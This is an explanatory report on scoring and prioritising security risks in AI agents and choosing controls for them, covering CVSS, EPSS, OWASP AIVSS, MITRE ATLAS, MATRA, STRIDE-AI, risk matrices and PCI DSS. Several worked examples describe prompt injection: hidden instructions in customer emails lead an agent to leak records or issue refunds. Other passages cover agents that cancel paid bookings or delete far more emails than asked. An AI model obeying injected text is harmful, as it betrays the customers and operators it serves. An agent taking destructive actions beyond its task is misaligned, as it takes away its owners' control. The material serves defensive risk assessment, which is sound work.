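The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures the severity of a vulnerability. An assessor records how an attacker would reach the flaw, whether the attack needs an account or some action by a user, and how much it would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these answers into a score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. Version 4.0 rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems an attacker could reach through it. Users can adjust the score for known attacks and for their own environment, but vendors' published scores usually omit these adjustments.

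The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE within 30 days. According to SANS, a security training organisation, a machine-learning model calculates this probability from about 1,400 signals, from sources such as exploit databases and reports on attackers' activity. Empirical Security (2026), the company behind the model, released version 5 in May and describes it as a 23% improvement. The probability covers attacks anywhere in the world, so if 100 CVEs each score 0.02, attackers should exploit about two of them within 30 days, but not necessarily at the retailer.

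Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* compares two flaws, one with a CVSS score of 9.8 that nobody exploits and one with a score of 7.2 that attackers are using now. A team that sorted its work by CVSS score alone would wrongly fix the unexploited flaw first.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of attacks, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. The list records which flaws have been attacked, without ranking them or forecasting new attacks.

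Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. A decision tree turns the answers into one of four results, from "Track" (fix it during routine updates) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). Two organisations can reach different decisions about the same flaw because the affected system matters more to one of them.

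### Weaknesses with no CVE number and no patch

The retailer's email assistant may follow instructions in a customer's message. This weakness comes from the retailer's own set-up and the way language models work, so it has no CVE number. Without one, it can't have an EPSS score or appear on CISA's list. Even with a number, it would probably not meet CISA's requirement for a clear remedy, since no update can guarantee that a model will never follow malicious instructions.

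Some prompt injection flaws in commercial products get CVE numbers. In 2025, Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker steal data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE number covers only that flaw, and fixing it did not make Copilot immune to other prompt injections.

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | Use for a weakness with no CVE number |
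|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Conditions of the attack and technical harm | Severity from 0 to 10 | Possible, but a poor fit for some AI attacks |
| EPSS | A CVE number and daily signals about attackers | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | None |
| CISA's list | A CVE number, evidence of attacks and a remedy | Listed or not listed | None |
| SSVC | Answers to four questions | One of four priorities | Possible, if the organisation supplies its own evidence |

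Anyone can calculate a CVSS score for a weakness, but the formula doesn't account for some kinds of AI attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) used version 3.1 and found no direct way to represent an attacker who runs up the owner's computing bill or traps an agent in a loop of tool calls. The study had to approximate these attacks with measures designed for other flaws, so quite different attacks received similar exploitability values.

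CVSS also leaves out the skill an attacker needs, which OWASP's older Risk Rating method includes. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), which scored the same attacks with both methods, suggests that skill may matter less now that attackers can get ready-made exploits and help from language models. On that view, the resources an attack requires are a better guide than skill.

A low CVSS score can also miss danger in written instructions. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-on "skills" for AI agents, some of them malicious. Skills that exposed data averaged a CVSS score of 1.84, and those with supply-chain problems averaged 2.30, both in the low band. A language model used as a judge still marked both types as suspicious, because the skills' instructions could send data out or load harmful components while running. This is a plausible blind spot in CVSS, but the disagreement alone doesn't prove that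 the judge was right.

SSVC needs the least adaptation. The retailer can answer SSVC's questions from its own tests and published incidents, and choose a response other than patching. An "Act" decision might mean capping refunds that afternoon or disconnecting the refund tool.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has tried to repair CVSS for agents with its AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, which starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount that depends on what the agent can do. AIVSS reached version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

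The assessor rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, variation between runs, opacity, memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents and self-modification. Two formulas then produce the score:

> Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

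The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

Suppose the retailer's assistant has a weakness with a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant gets 1 for issuing refunds on its own and 1 for letting customers' text determine its actions. It gets 0.5 each for tools, context, variation and opacity, and 0 for the other four features, for a total of 4. With a published exploit, the uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.55, which raises the score to 7.6, or high. Strong mitigations would reduce it to 5.1, or medium.

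Under the formula, an agent with a total of 6.5 would score 6.3 even for a flaw with a CVSS score of 0, so the result partly measures the agent instead of the flaw. OWASP partly accepts this. For an example flaw whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, it advises the owner to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the patch.

The mitigation factor causes a bigger problem. Strong mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7, so the weakness can never rank as high or critical, however much damage it could do. They also never cut the score by more than a third, even if a permission change has made the damage impossible. An assessor would have to reflect that change by lowering the CVSS score or the agent's ratings. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional figure based on consensus and plans to revise it as organisations report how well mitigations work.

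The threat multiplier is nearly the same for a published exploit as for active attacks. OWASP reasons that attackers can reuse a prompt injection with little work because it is ordinary language, and that AI tools can turn a description of a flaw into an attack. This seems reasonable for prompt injection but less so for attacks that need access to a company's training pipeline.

OWASP also warns that its scores rank findings but do not measure how far apart they are. It advises users not to average the scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical. It considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses from medium to high, but small differences in judgement can move a score across that line. If a second assessor rated four of the assistant's features one step (0.5) lower, the assistant's score would fall from 7.6 to 6.8. OWASP is working on an SSVC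 decision tree for agents that would supplement the scores, which might make such borderline cases easier to discuss.

### MITRE's labels for attack techniques

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It doesn't require a CVE number, so it can cover weaknesses that EPSS and CISA's list miss. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for the evidence behind each technique:

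- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a simulated attack or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can now filter the catalogue by these labels. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that the project's latest phase contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A team that copied the labels into its risk register a year ago should therefore check them again.

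One incident is enough to make a technique "realized", so the label does not indicate how often attacks happen or succeed. It also does not measure the risk to a particular organization. An attack on training data may be "realized" somewhere, but it hardly matters to a retailer that trains no models and whose supplier checks its data. It is also a mistake to dismiss a technique that is only "feasible", because the label can lag behind what attackers are doing. Developers took a long time to notice most of the 2026 breaches that EFF described.

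### Rating a threat to one system with MATRA

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, set out a method for ranking threats to a particular agent. It works backwards from the harm:

1. Rate the impact of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset as low, moderate or high.
2. Draw an attack tree for each serious outcome. The outcome is at the top, and below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for achieving each objective, and the specific routes through this system.
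3. For each route, compare the attacker's capability with the skill required. The fit is high if the attacker is skilled enough, moderate if the attacker falls one level short and low if the gap is two levels.
4. Estimate the chance that the route would succeed against the existing controls.
5. Combine the fit and the chance of success into a likelihood, using the table below.
6. Take the highest likelihood within each objective, since an attacker will choose the easiest route.
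7. Take the lowest of those results across the objectives, since the attacker has to achieve all of them.
8. Count low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, and multiply likelihood by impact.

| Fit between attacker and route | Low chance of success | Moderate chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

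#### The customer-data case

Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical developer who runs an online booking platform and uses OpenClaw as an assistant. The agent reads and answers support emails, chats with the developer, runs commands and can query the live customer database. The researchers identified nine harmful outcomes and rated eight of them high-impact.

In the main example, a malicious customer with little technical skill tries to obtain other customers' records by sending a support email that contains hidden instructions. The customer must both make the AI agent follow the instructions and get the records out of the system.

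| Controls | Making the agent obey | Getting the data out | Overall likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and cleaned output | High | Low | Low | High | 3 |

The sandbox stops the agent's commands from sending data over the network. But the email and chat tools run outside it, so the data can still leave through them. Since the method uses the highest likelihood within an objective, closing one route doesn't lower the objective's likelihood while another is just as easy.

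The risk falls to 3 when the developer also limits which addresses the agent can email and removes or rewrites any web addresses in its messages that could carry data. The improvement comes entirely from the second objective, because the agent must still read customers' emails and is just as likely to obey the hostile one.

Someone who tested these controls one at a time would probably reject them all, because each alone leaves the score at 9. Controls that close parallel routes have to be scored as a set. Van hamme and colleagues partly address this by also looking at the full attack surface, meaning all the routes that remain open. On that view, the sandbox is an improvement even though the headline score stays the same.

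The allow-list also needs more care than you would expect from the score. The attacker is a customer, and a support agent normally has to reply to customers. If the list includes every customer, the agent can still email the records to the attacker. The developer might have to limit the agent to drafting replies and have a person send them.

The final score depends heavily on how well the customer's capability is judged to fit the routes out of the system. MATRA's tables give a risk of 3 only if that fit is moderate. If the routes needed no more skill than the customer has, the fit would be high, the likelihood would be moderate even with a low chance of success, and the risk would be 6.

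#### Harm without an attacker

MATRA uses the same steps for accidents, except that the assessor replaces the attacker's capability with the chance that the fault occurs on its own. In one example, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent cancels all bookings that old, including paid ones. This resembles the mistake in Anthropic's case of the deleted emails.

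Van hamme and colleagues score this risk at 6 and reduce it to 3 by giving the agent read-only access to the database. The sandbox doesn't help, because the agent needs the database to do its work. But read-only access stops the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which is its task. They also suggest having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent, which would let the agent do the task.

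The score of 6 also depends on which impact rating is used. Van hamme and colleagues rate deliberate corruption of the database as high-impact and accidental corruption as moderate, but their method applies the highest rating to the whole outcome. Using the rating for accidental corruption would lower the risk score to 4.

#### What the highest and lowest values leave out

Taking the highest value treats five moderate routes as no more dangerous than one. If an attacker could try five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, at least one would work about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. Engelberg and colleagues' scoring system for company assets counts every attack path, but each additional path adds less to the score. Going from one path to three raises the score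 noticeably, while going from 30 to 40 barely changes it. They tested whether the system behaved as designed but did not test whether it predicted breaches.

Taking the lowest value across objectives can overstate an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of two independent objectives, the lowest value is 50%, but the chance of achieving both is 25%. In practice the objectives are often linked, because an agent that has accepted some hostile instructions may well carry out the rest. The lowest value may therefore be closer to the truth than the product.

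Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings depend on expert judgement and that analysts can only include techniques they know about. Nobody attacked the system to check the fall from 9 to 3, so it is a structured opinion about the controls. Simulated attacks could replace some of the guesses with test results. The method has so far been applied to a single agent and might need changes for groups of agents that pass instructions to one another.

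Its main advantage over a general score is that someone else can find the judgement they disagree with. A colleague who thinks the email route is harder than the analyst assumed can change that one rating and recalculate the result.

### STRIDE-AI's five-by-five scale

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, an established checklist of six kinds of threat, to AI systems. It then rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

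Their example is a chatbot that read customer emails in a test environment. They rated hidden instructions in an email at 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a critical score of 20. After they cleaned the incoming text and marked it more clearly as data, they lowered the likelihood to 2, for a medium score of 10. They based the change on a fall in the success rate of their test attacks. This is stronger evidence than opinion alone, though it comes from one small model.

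The likelihood scale is unclear about what it measures. It defines scores by the effort an attack takes. A 1 means the attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, and a 5 means automated tools make it easy. But cleaning the incoming text didn't make attack tools any scarcer, so the fall from 4 to 2 must reflect a lower chance of success. MATRA rates the attacker's skill and the chance of success separately, so its users can see which of the two a control has changed.

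Five levels allow finer distinctions than MATRA's three, but only if different assessors would choose the same level. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors.

### Why multiplying ratings can mislead

Ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring how far apart they are. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but it may be 100 times worse rather than twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measured amounts.

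Suppose the retailer uses STRIDE-AI's bands. Its likelihood levels stand for yearly chances of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%, and its impact levels rise tenfold each time, from £1,000 to £10 million. Three threats might then look like this:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Band | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 5 (90%) | 2 (£10,000) | 10 | Medium | £9,000 |
| Leak of customer records | 2 (5%) | 4 (£1 million) | 8 | Medium | £50,000 |
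| Corruption of all orders | 1 (1%) | 5 (£10 million) | 5 | Low | £100,000 |

The scores rank the threats in the reverse order of their expected losses. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. He also showed that this problem is worst when frequent events do little harm and rare events do a lot, which is true of many security threats.

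MATRA's smaller scale has a similar weakness. A likely event with low impact and an unlikely event with high impact both score 3, but they can need very different responses, such as a spending cap for the first and a tested recovery plan for the second.

Combining broad bands for likelihood and impact, instead of multiplying their scores, can change the ranking again. Using OWASP's Risk Rating, *LLM in the Middle* scores one attack 33.1 and labels it "medium", but scores another 32.1 and labels it "high". The labels come from a table of these bands, and only the second attack's impact is large enough for the high band. A team that sorted by label would therefore start with the second attack, despite its lower score.

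Calculating expected losses avoids these contradictions, but it requires probabilities that few organisations can estimate well for AI attacks. A sensible compromise is to use ratings for quick sorting, write down what each level means in money and yearly frequency, and show likelihood and impact next to the score. Threats with the highest impact deserve a separate review, however unlikely they seem.

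### How organisations rank threats in practice

Most organisations rely on published lists, money already committed to certain problems, or the opinions of a group of experts, rather than building an attack tree for every system.

#### OWASP's vote and its incident records

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ten main risks for applications built on language models on 3 August. Hundreds of practitioners contributed, as before, but this time the project also compared their votes with records of actual incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

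Prompt injection ranked first, although it would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

OWASP's explanation could be true, but the same reasoning could explain away a low count for any risk that people worry about. The count could also be low because a company that finds a hostile instruction in its own assistant's inbox has no obligation to report it to a vulnerability database. Some injections may also be classified as something else, since one that leaks a customer's address could count as either prompt injection or disclosure of sensitive information. To test its explanation, OWASP would need to compare attack attempts with successes at organisations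 with strong and weak defences.

Misinformation showed the reverse pattern, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records, and it finished seventh. Practitioners may be judging the risk by older chatbots, but a confident wrong answer does more damage when an agent acts on it than when a person reads it. Wrong answers are also very common and easy to recognise in public, which would increase their number in the records but not their severity.

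The two sources agreed much more closely on disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked second, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Agreement between two imperfect sources is better evidence than either alone, although incidents in the news may have influenced the vote.

The way a list defines its categories also affects the ranking. OWASP's AIVSS ranks ten risks to agents by severity, as judged by experts. Tool misuse comes first, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last. But OWASP gives hidden instructions as one cause of tool misuse. Prompt injection can therefore look like the greatest risk or a minor one, depending on whether a list groups problems by cause or by result.

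A general list works best as a check for omissions. The retailer's public question page cannot change anything, so excessive agency is a small concern there even though it ranks third overall.

#### Google's bug bounty

Google puts a price on the harm. In October 2025 it opened a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, for its AI products. As SecurityWeek reports, the payment depends on what an attacker could do and which product is affected:

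| Result of the attack | Flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps | Standard products, such as AI Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | Up to $20,000 | Up to $15,000 |
| Stealing sensitive data | Up to $15,000 | Up to $15,000 |

Google's AI bug bounty can pay up to $30,000 for a single report after multipliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Researchers have to demonstrate a clear threat, so a trick that only makes a model behave strangely may earn nothing.

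Product tiers add context to the ranking, since the same weakness matters more in a product that more people depend on. But the payments are a poor measure of relative harm, because Google also has to set them high enough to attract researchers, and a flaw worth $20,000 to Google may be worth more or less to a criminal.

#### Separating importance from cost-effectiveness

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues took another approach in *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026). They asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to score possible projects by their importance to AI security, and seven more experts to rate how difficult the projects would be. They then calculated each project's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing.

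Sharing information about incidents and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents are the only projects in both the top ten for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance and rules for what agents may access ranked third, but neither made the cost-effectiveness list. The first-ranked project for cost-effectiveness, a public library of security tools and guidance, was not in the top ten for importance.

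These are priorities for the whole field, especially the developers of the most capable models, so a retailer cannot tell from them which threat is easiest to exploit. The group was also small, and some of the researchers had a financial interest in the results. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks on AI systems, and standards for such attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The researchers disclosed this, and RAND, a research organisation involved in the study, had independent reviewers check the method and recommendations for bias.

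The separation is still useful inside a single company. A leak of customer records might be the retailer's largest risk, but closing every route to one could take months. A £50 cap on refunds deals with a smaller risk, but if a developer can add it in an afternoon, the retailer has little reason to wait.

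## Choosing controls and justifying departures from a baseline

Once an organisation has ranked its threats, it is usually quicker to start from a published baseline and record every departure from it than to choose controls for each threat from scratch. The resulting choices are also usually easier for an outsider to check.

### From a baseline to a tailored set

Under NIST's procedure, the retailer takes the baseline for the system's impact level, applies an overlay if a suitable one exists, tailors the result and has a responsible official approve the written reasons. The retailer's contract summariser, for example, would start from the moderate baseline.

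When NIST set the baselines, it assumed, among other things, that the organisation has the staff and money to put the controls in place. It admits this may not be true of small businesses. The baselines do not address malicious insiders or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. An organisation that faces either will probably need extra controls, even if it starts from the high baseline.

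An overlay would normally come next. According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, it can adjust a baseline or be a complete set of controls built independently. NIST has not finished its AI overlays, so for now the retailer has to do that work itself while tailoring. Its record for the contract summariser might include these entries:

| Control | Decision | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate processing site | Remove | Availability is low; staff can read the contracts themselves |
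| Least privilege | Keep and specify | The tool may read the contracts folder and nothing else |
| Event logging | Keep and fill in the blanks | Log every search and every document returned |
| Separation of duties | Replace | Only one employee can run the tool, so the finance team checks its logs each week |
| Data sanitisation (in no baseline) | Add | Suppliers write the contracts, so the tool strips links and images from its output |

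The first entry relies on the separate ratings that determine a system's overall level. If the highest-rating rule raised the whole system to moderate but its availability rating was lower, NIST allows an organisation to downgrade or remove a control that supports only availability. A risk assessment must support the change, and the change must not weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

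The weekly log check is a compensating control, a different control accepted in place of a required one because it gives comparable protection. NIST suggests more frequent auditing for small organisations that cannot separate duties. The retailer has to explain why it couldn't use the original control and how the substitute meets the same need, then accept any remaining risk from the substitution. High cost can justify a substitute, but the organisation still needs protection.

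The record has to account for every control in the baseline, and the retailer cannot remove a control that the law requires. NIST also recommends considering controls that serve the same purpose as a group, because the failure of one may not matter if others do the same job. Adding a single control also may not reduce risk by itself. In MATRA's booking-platform example, the sandbox did not lower the risk score until the developer closed the other routes.

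### Existing controls for AI threats

Until NIST publishes its overlays, MITRE's *SAFE-AI* can partly substitute for them. Kressel and colleagues list 100 controls from NIST's catalogue that AI may affect. They match these controls to threats and to four parts of a system: its environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the model and the data. For each threat, they describe the risk that remains.

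For indirect prompt injection, they select six controls, all on the AI platform: least privilege, review of audit records, restrictions on who can change the system, protection against malicious code, monitoring and input validation. They warn that these controls offer only limited protection, because hostile prompts can come from any data source the organisation doesn't control.

Two of the six, least privilege and input validation, are missing from NIST's low baseline. If the retailer had a low-impact agent that reads outsiders' emails and books meeting rooms, it could follow the low baseline exactly without limiting the agent to the access it needs. Penetration testing, in which testers attack the system, appears only in the high baseline, and at least 14 of the 100 controls appear in no baseline. The retailer would have to add these controls itself, which makes tailoring more important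 for AI than for the ordinary office systems that the baselines suit best.

In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel and colleagues say that the customer and the supplier of an outside AI service usually share responsibility for a control. The supplier might protect the servers that run the model, for example, while the retailer using the service decides which customer records the model can read. If the plan does not assign a task, each party may assume that the other has done it.

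A mapping like this shows which controls are relevant, but not how well they work. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) acknowledge this in *The Unified Control Framework* about their own mapping of 42 controls to about 50 risks. They work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They assume that each control meaningfully reduces its matched risks, but that the amount depends on the context and how the organisation implements it, so two organisations could use the same control and get very different protection.

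### RAND's security levels for model weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels for companies that train the most capable models, based on the attacker a company needs to stop rather than the harm a failure would do. Each level has a package of controls meant to prevent a certain class of attacker from stealing model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
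|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

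Fixed packages make sense here because a thief needs only one route to the weights. A company that encrypts its storage but lets hundreds of employees copy the files has not meaningfully reached a higher security level. RAND therefore combined measures such as reducing the number of copies, limiting who can access them, monitoring insiders and testing the defences. It called these packages preliminary. It also judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

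Developers have mainly used the levels as targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but not the most sophisticated state attackers. One of its controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice. Companies revise these policies often, so the current versions may differ.

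Policymakers have been more reluctant to adopt the levels directly. A March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set SL3 as a minimum for the most capable models. The final code, published that July, instead has developers specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This gives developers more choice but makes their promises harder to compare.

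The levels cover only the theft of weights. A model developer could reach SL4 and still sell an email agent that issues refunds to anyone who sends a persuasive request. The levels also don't help a retailer that rents access to a model, because it has no weights to protect.

### How the payment-card industry handles departures

Businesses that handle payment cards have a detailed system for departing from prescribed controls. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets out specific requirements, a way to test each one and, in most cases, its objective. For example, a firm must identify and approve every type of connection its network allows and have a business need for each. An assessor checks the list of approved connections, then checks that the network's settings match it. The objective is to stop unauthorised traffic from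 entering or leaving the network.

The firm can meet the requirement in three ways:

| Route | When the firm can use it | What the firm has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Defined approach | Always | It has the control as written |
| Compensating control | A genuine technical or business constraint prevents it from using the control as written | The substitute gives a similar level of defence |
| Customised approach | It prefers a different control | Its control meets the objective and protects at least as well as the original |

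A compensating control might suit an old payment terminal that cannot run the required software. The firm has to document the constraint, and an assessor reviews the compensating control every year. *PCI DSS v4.0*, a 2022 interview from the PCI Security Standards Council, explains that a compensating control cannot excuse a past failure. A firm that forgot a security scan in March, for example, cannot make up for it with extra monitoring in June.

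The customised approach came in with version 4.0, after firms asked for more freedom to use new technology. Suppose a firm wants to replace its list of approved connections with software that checks the identity of every user and device before allowing any connection. Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, sets out what happens next:

1. The firm documents the new control and explains how it meets the objective.
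2. It analyses the risks to show that the control gives at least equivalent protection.
3. It tests the control and describes how it will keep checking that the control works.
4. An assessor reviews the documents, designs tests for this particular control and carries them out.

Senior management must approve the evidence, and the firm must repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months, according to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard. An assessor who helped design the control must not assess it.

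The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* points out that firms cannot customise the PCI DSS ban on keeping sensitive authentication data, such as a card's security code, after a payment has been authorised. Schellman's *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach* explains that firms that assess themselves cannot use the customised approach at all. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, recommends the approach only for organisations with strong risk management and the staff to design, test and maintain their own controls.

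### Would the customised approach work for AI?

To some extent it already applies, because the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* state that using AI does not remove any requirement of the council's standards. A firm whose AI agent handles card data therefore has to meet PCI DSS in one of the three ways. The council published a further supplement on AI security in September 2026, announced in *Just Published* (Malone, 2026).

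The EU's code of practice takes a similar approach for the most capable models. It lists security measures and their objectives, and a developer that departs from a listed measure must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. The code has no yearly independent assessment like PCI DSS's, so it depends more on the developer's own account.

Proving that a substitute is equivalent to a required control is hardest when the required control acts on the model's behaviour. For example, a rule might require a filter for hostile instructions, with the objective that "hostile text cannot influence the agent". No known filter achieves this, so neither the required control nor a substitute could pass. The rule could instead require the substitute to work as well as the filter, but the result of that comparison may change when the model is updated or attackers try something new, so an assessor's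 approval could rest on tests that are out of date within months.

The comparison is much easier if the objective describes a consequence, such as "a stranger's message cannot cause a payment to an account that staff have not approved". The assessor can bypass the model and send forbidden payment requests to the payment software. If the software refuses them all, the assessor has good evidence that it would also refuse them from a manipulated agent. A rule-writer could therefore allow wide customisation of controls that limit consequences and be stricter about substitutes that depend on how a model responds.

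Who may customise controls also matters. OWASP advises organisations that face outcome-based rules, such as the EU AI Act, to add a process for showing that they have reduced their risks sufficiently. Many small firms could not do this well. PCI DSS keeps self-assessing firms on the standard list and allows compensating controls for genuine constraints. This approach seems reasonable for AI too, as long as the list is short enough for those firms to follow.

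### What each control guarantees when the model is fooled

Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never follow a hostile instruction, so it is useful to ask what protection remains if it does.

| Control | Protection left once the model is fooled | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | None from the filter, because the instruction has already passed it | False alarms, delay, computing |
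| Model training | None from the training, because it has already failed | Expensive to develop and hard for customers to verify |
| Limits on permissions | The agent cannot use access it does not have | Lost functions and constant upkeep |
| Isolation | Damage stays inside the sandbox, unless a tool reaches outside it | Set-up work and blocked tasks |
| Fixed policy check | The software refuses any action that breaks a written rule | Refusal of some legitimate actions |
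| Human approval | A person may notice the problem | Staff time, delay and approval fatigue |

#### Filters and model training

A filter can look accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 emails a day, of which ten are hostile. A filter that catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag nine hostile emails and about 100 genuine ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. If the retailer deletes every flagged email, it loses the genuine ones, and if staff read them, it pays for their time. Li and colleagues add that agents make this worse because they read large amounts of outside text and take many steps, so even a short delay at each step adds up.

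Training a model to give its developer's instructions priority avoids the false alarms but has its own problems. Li and colleagues explain that models tend to give more weight to recent text and to the latest request, which can override an earlier restriction. They also report that newer models generally do better, but mostly in tests of harmless conflicts, such as whether to write in capital letters. A model that does well in these tests might still send someone's address to a stranger.

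#### Permissions and isolation

Limits on permissions work however persuasive an attack is. An agent with no access to the payroll system cannot leak payroll data from it. Deciding what access an agent needs is difficult. Li and colleagues warn that very detailed permissions, though they look safer, are hard to write, check and maintain on a large scale. They suggest starting with roles, as companies do for employees, and adding a limit on the total risk an agent can take. The retailer might let its agent issue refunds of up to £50 but stop it once the day's refunds reach £1,000.

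Groups of agents can get around these limits. If an email agent cannot issue refunds but can send refund requests to a payments agent, a hostile email may still trigger a refund. The payments agent needs to check whether the original request was authorised, not just whether it came from another agent in the group.

Isolation usually means a sandbox, but developers can also isolate untrusted text inside the agent. In the CaMeL design, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot call tools. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. A hostile email might still supply a false delivery date, but it cannot add a step to the plan. Li and colleagues note that this design depends on knowing the legitimate sequences of actions in advance. It therefore works better for an agent that handles every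 return the same way than for one that does whatever an employee asks.

#### Fixed checks and human approval

Li and colleagues argue that every agent system needs at least one layer of conventional code that blocks prohibited actions whatever the model produces. Examples include lists of permitted tools, limits on how often an agent can delete files, and checks on the details of each request. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests similar limits in its AI principles for agents that make purchases, such as a payment token that works only for a short time, with one merchant, and up to a set total.

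A fixed check enforces only the rule as written. If a company limits each refund to £50 but sets no daily limit, fraudsters could split a large claim into small ones. The £50 limit would also block a legitimate refund for a £60 coat unless staff could make exceptions.

Human approval can catch mistakes that no written rule describes. For example, a person could notice that an agent was about to delete 1,160 emails when the user meant 40. But approval becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. *SAFE-AI* recommends human approval for all actions as a defence against excessive agency, but asking for approval that often seems likely to make it less reliable.

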